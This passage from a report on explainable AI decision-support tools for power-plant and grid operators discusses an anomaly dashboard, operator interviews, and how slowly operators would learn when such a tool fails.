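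The dashboard uses the same gap to explain the score. A chart shows how much each sensor contributed, and selecting a sensor displays its actual readings beside the network's expected values. The dashboard also lists related alarms and marks similar past events. If one of those events was a clogged coal mill, the crew could check the mill first.

In September 2023, five operators with between a few months' and 40 years' experience saw a presentation of the dashboard and then gave interviews of about 15 minutes each. All five found the dashboard very helpful. They rated the sensor chart highest because it would show where to send a colleague to look. Like the engineer who tried ACAT, they wanted plain names instead of equipment codes. They also insisted that the AI should only raise alerts and never intervene by itself.

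The evidence shows only that operators liked the explanations, though Dix and colleagues conclude that the interviews confirm the explanations' value. No operator had to use the dashboard to diagnose a fault, spot a false alarm or predict what the network would flag next. The operators seem to have valued quick access to plant information, such as normal sensor ranges, that was hard to find on their existing screens. Dix and colleagues say that the explanations give insight into the state of the plant as well as into the model.

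That is a sensible aim for a grid tool too, since an operator who can see the physical problem has less need to understand the software. The Boxberg crew also had a check on the tool that grid operators often lack, because a field operator could walk to the mill and look.

Some evidence suggests that transparency improves plant operators' performance, not just how they feel about a system. Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, cite a nuclear plant study in which operators supervised automation better when they could see which components were running, how they worked and how they interacted. Because designers can show how a component works only if they know it themselves, the result supports explaining remedial action schemes more directly than it supports explaining neural networks.

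### From short experiments to the grid

The game with Marvin shows that people can learn when an unexplained system fails, but learning was far easier in the game than it would be in a control room. If half of Marvin's objects were small and half were circles, independently of each other, a quarter were small circles, and the worker who needed 45 rounds had about 11 chances to see Marvin go wrong. If one in 100 of a grid tool's recommendations is bad, and an operator receives two recommendations a shift for 200 shifts a year, the operator would need nearly three years to receive 11 bad ones, and the developers would probably have retrained the tool by then.

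Even this assumes that the operator finds out about every mistake. Marvin's players learned the result of each decision at once, whereas grid operators often never learn what the other choice would have done. An operator could use a tool for years and grow more confident in it without learning any more about when it fails.

Onboarding could shorten this, since trainers can collect a tool's failures from thousands of simulated cases and show them in an afternoon. Experiments so far give only modest support for this idea. Lessons improved joint accuracy on one of two tasks. The study that measured how well people anticipate failures tested them straight after teaching, on questions they had already seen, so it does not show whether they would remember the lesson when a failure occurred eight months later.

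The tasks were also simpler than an operator's. A person guessing between two classes is right half the time, but even Dmitruka and Freivalds's small network selected from 219 switching actions, so an operator would rarely guess its exact output.

Operators' professional knowledge could help them, because they can recognise some bad advice from the physics without a mental model of the tool. It could also mislead them, because they may expect the tool to fail only on the cases that people find hard, and a learned model can fail on a case that any trainee would find easy.

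The engineer who tested ACAT noticed within seven scenarios that it recommended cutting off customers too readily, which is weak evidence that professionals can learn a tool's tendencies quickly. Bansal and colleagues' results suggest that people should notice this kind of fault, because it was frequent, followed a simple pattern and was visible in the advice itself. An operator could use a tool for years before seeing a fault that occurs only when two particular lines are out of service together.
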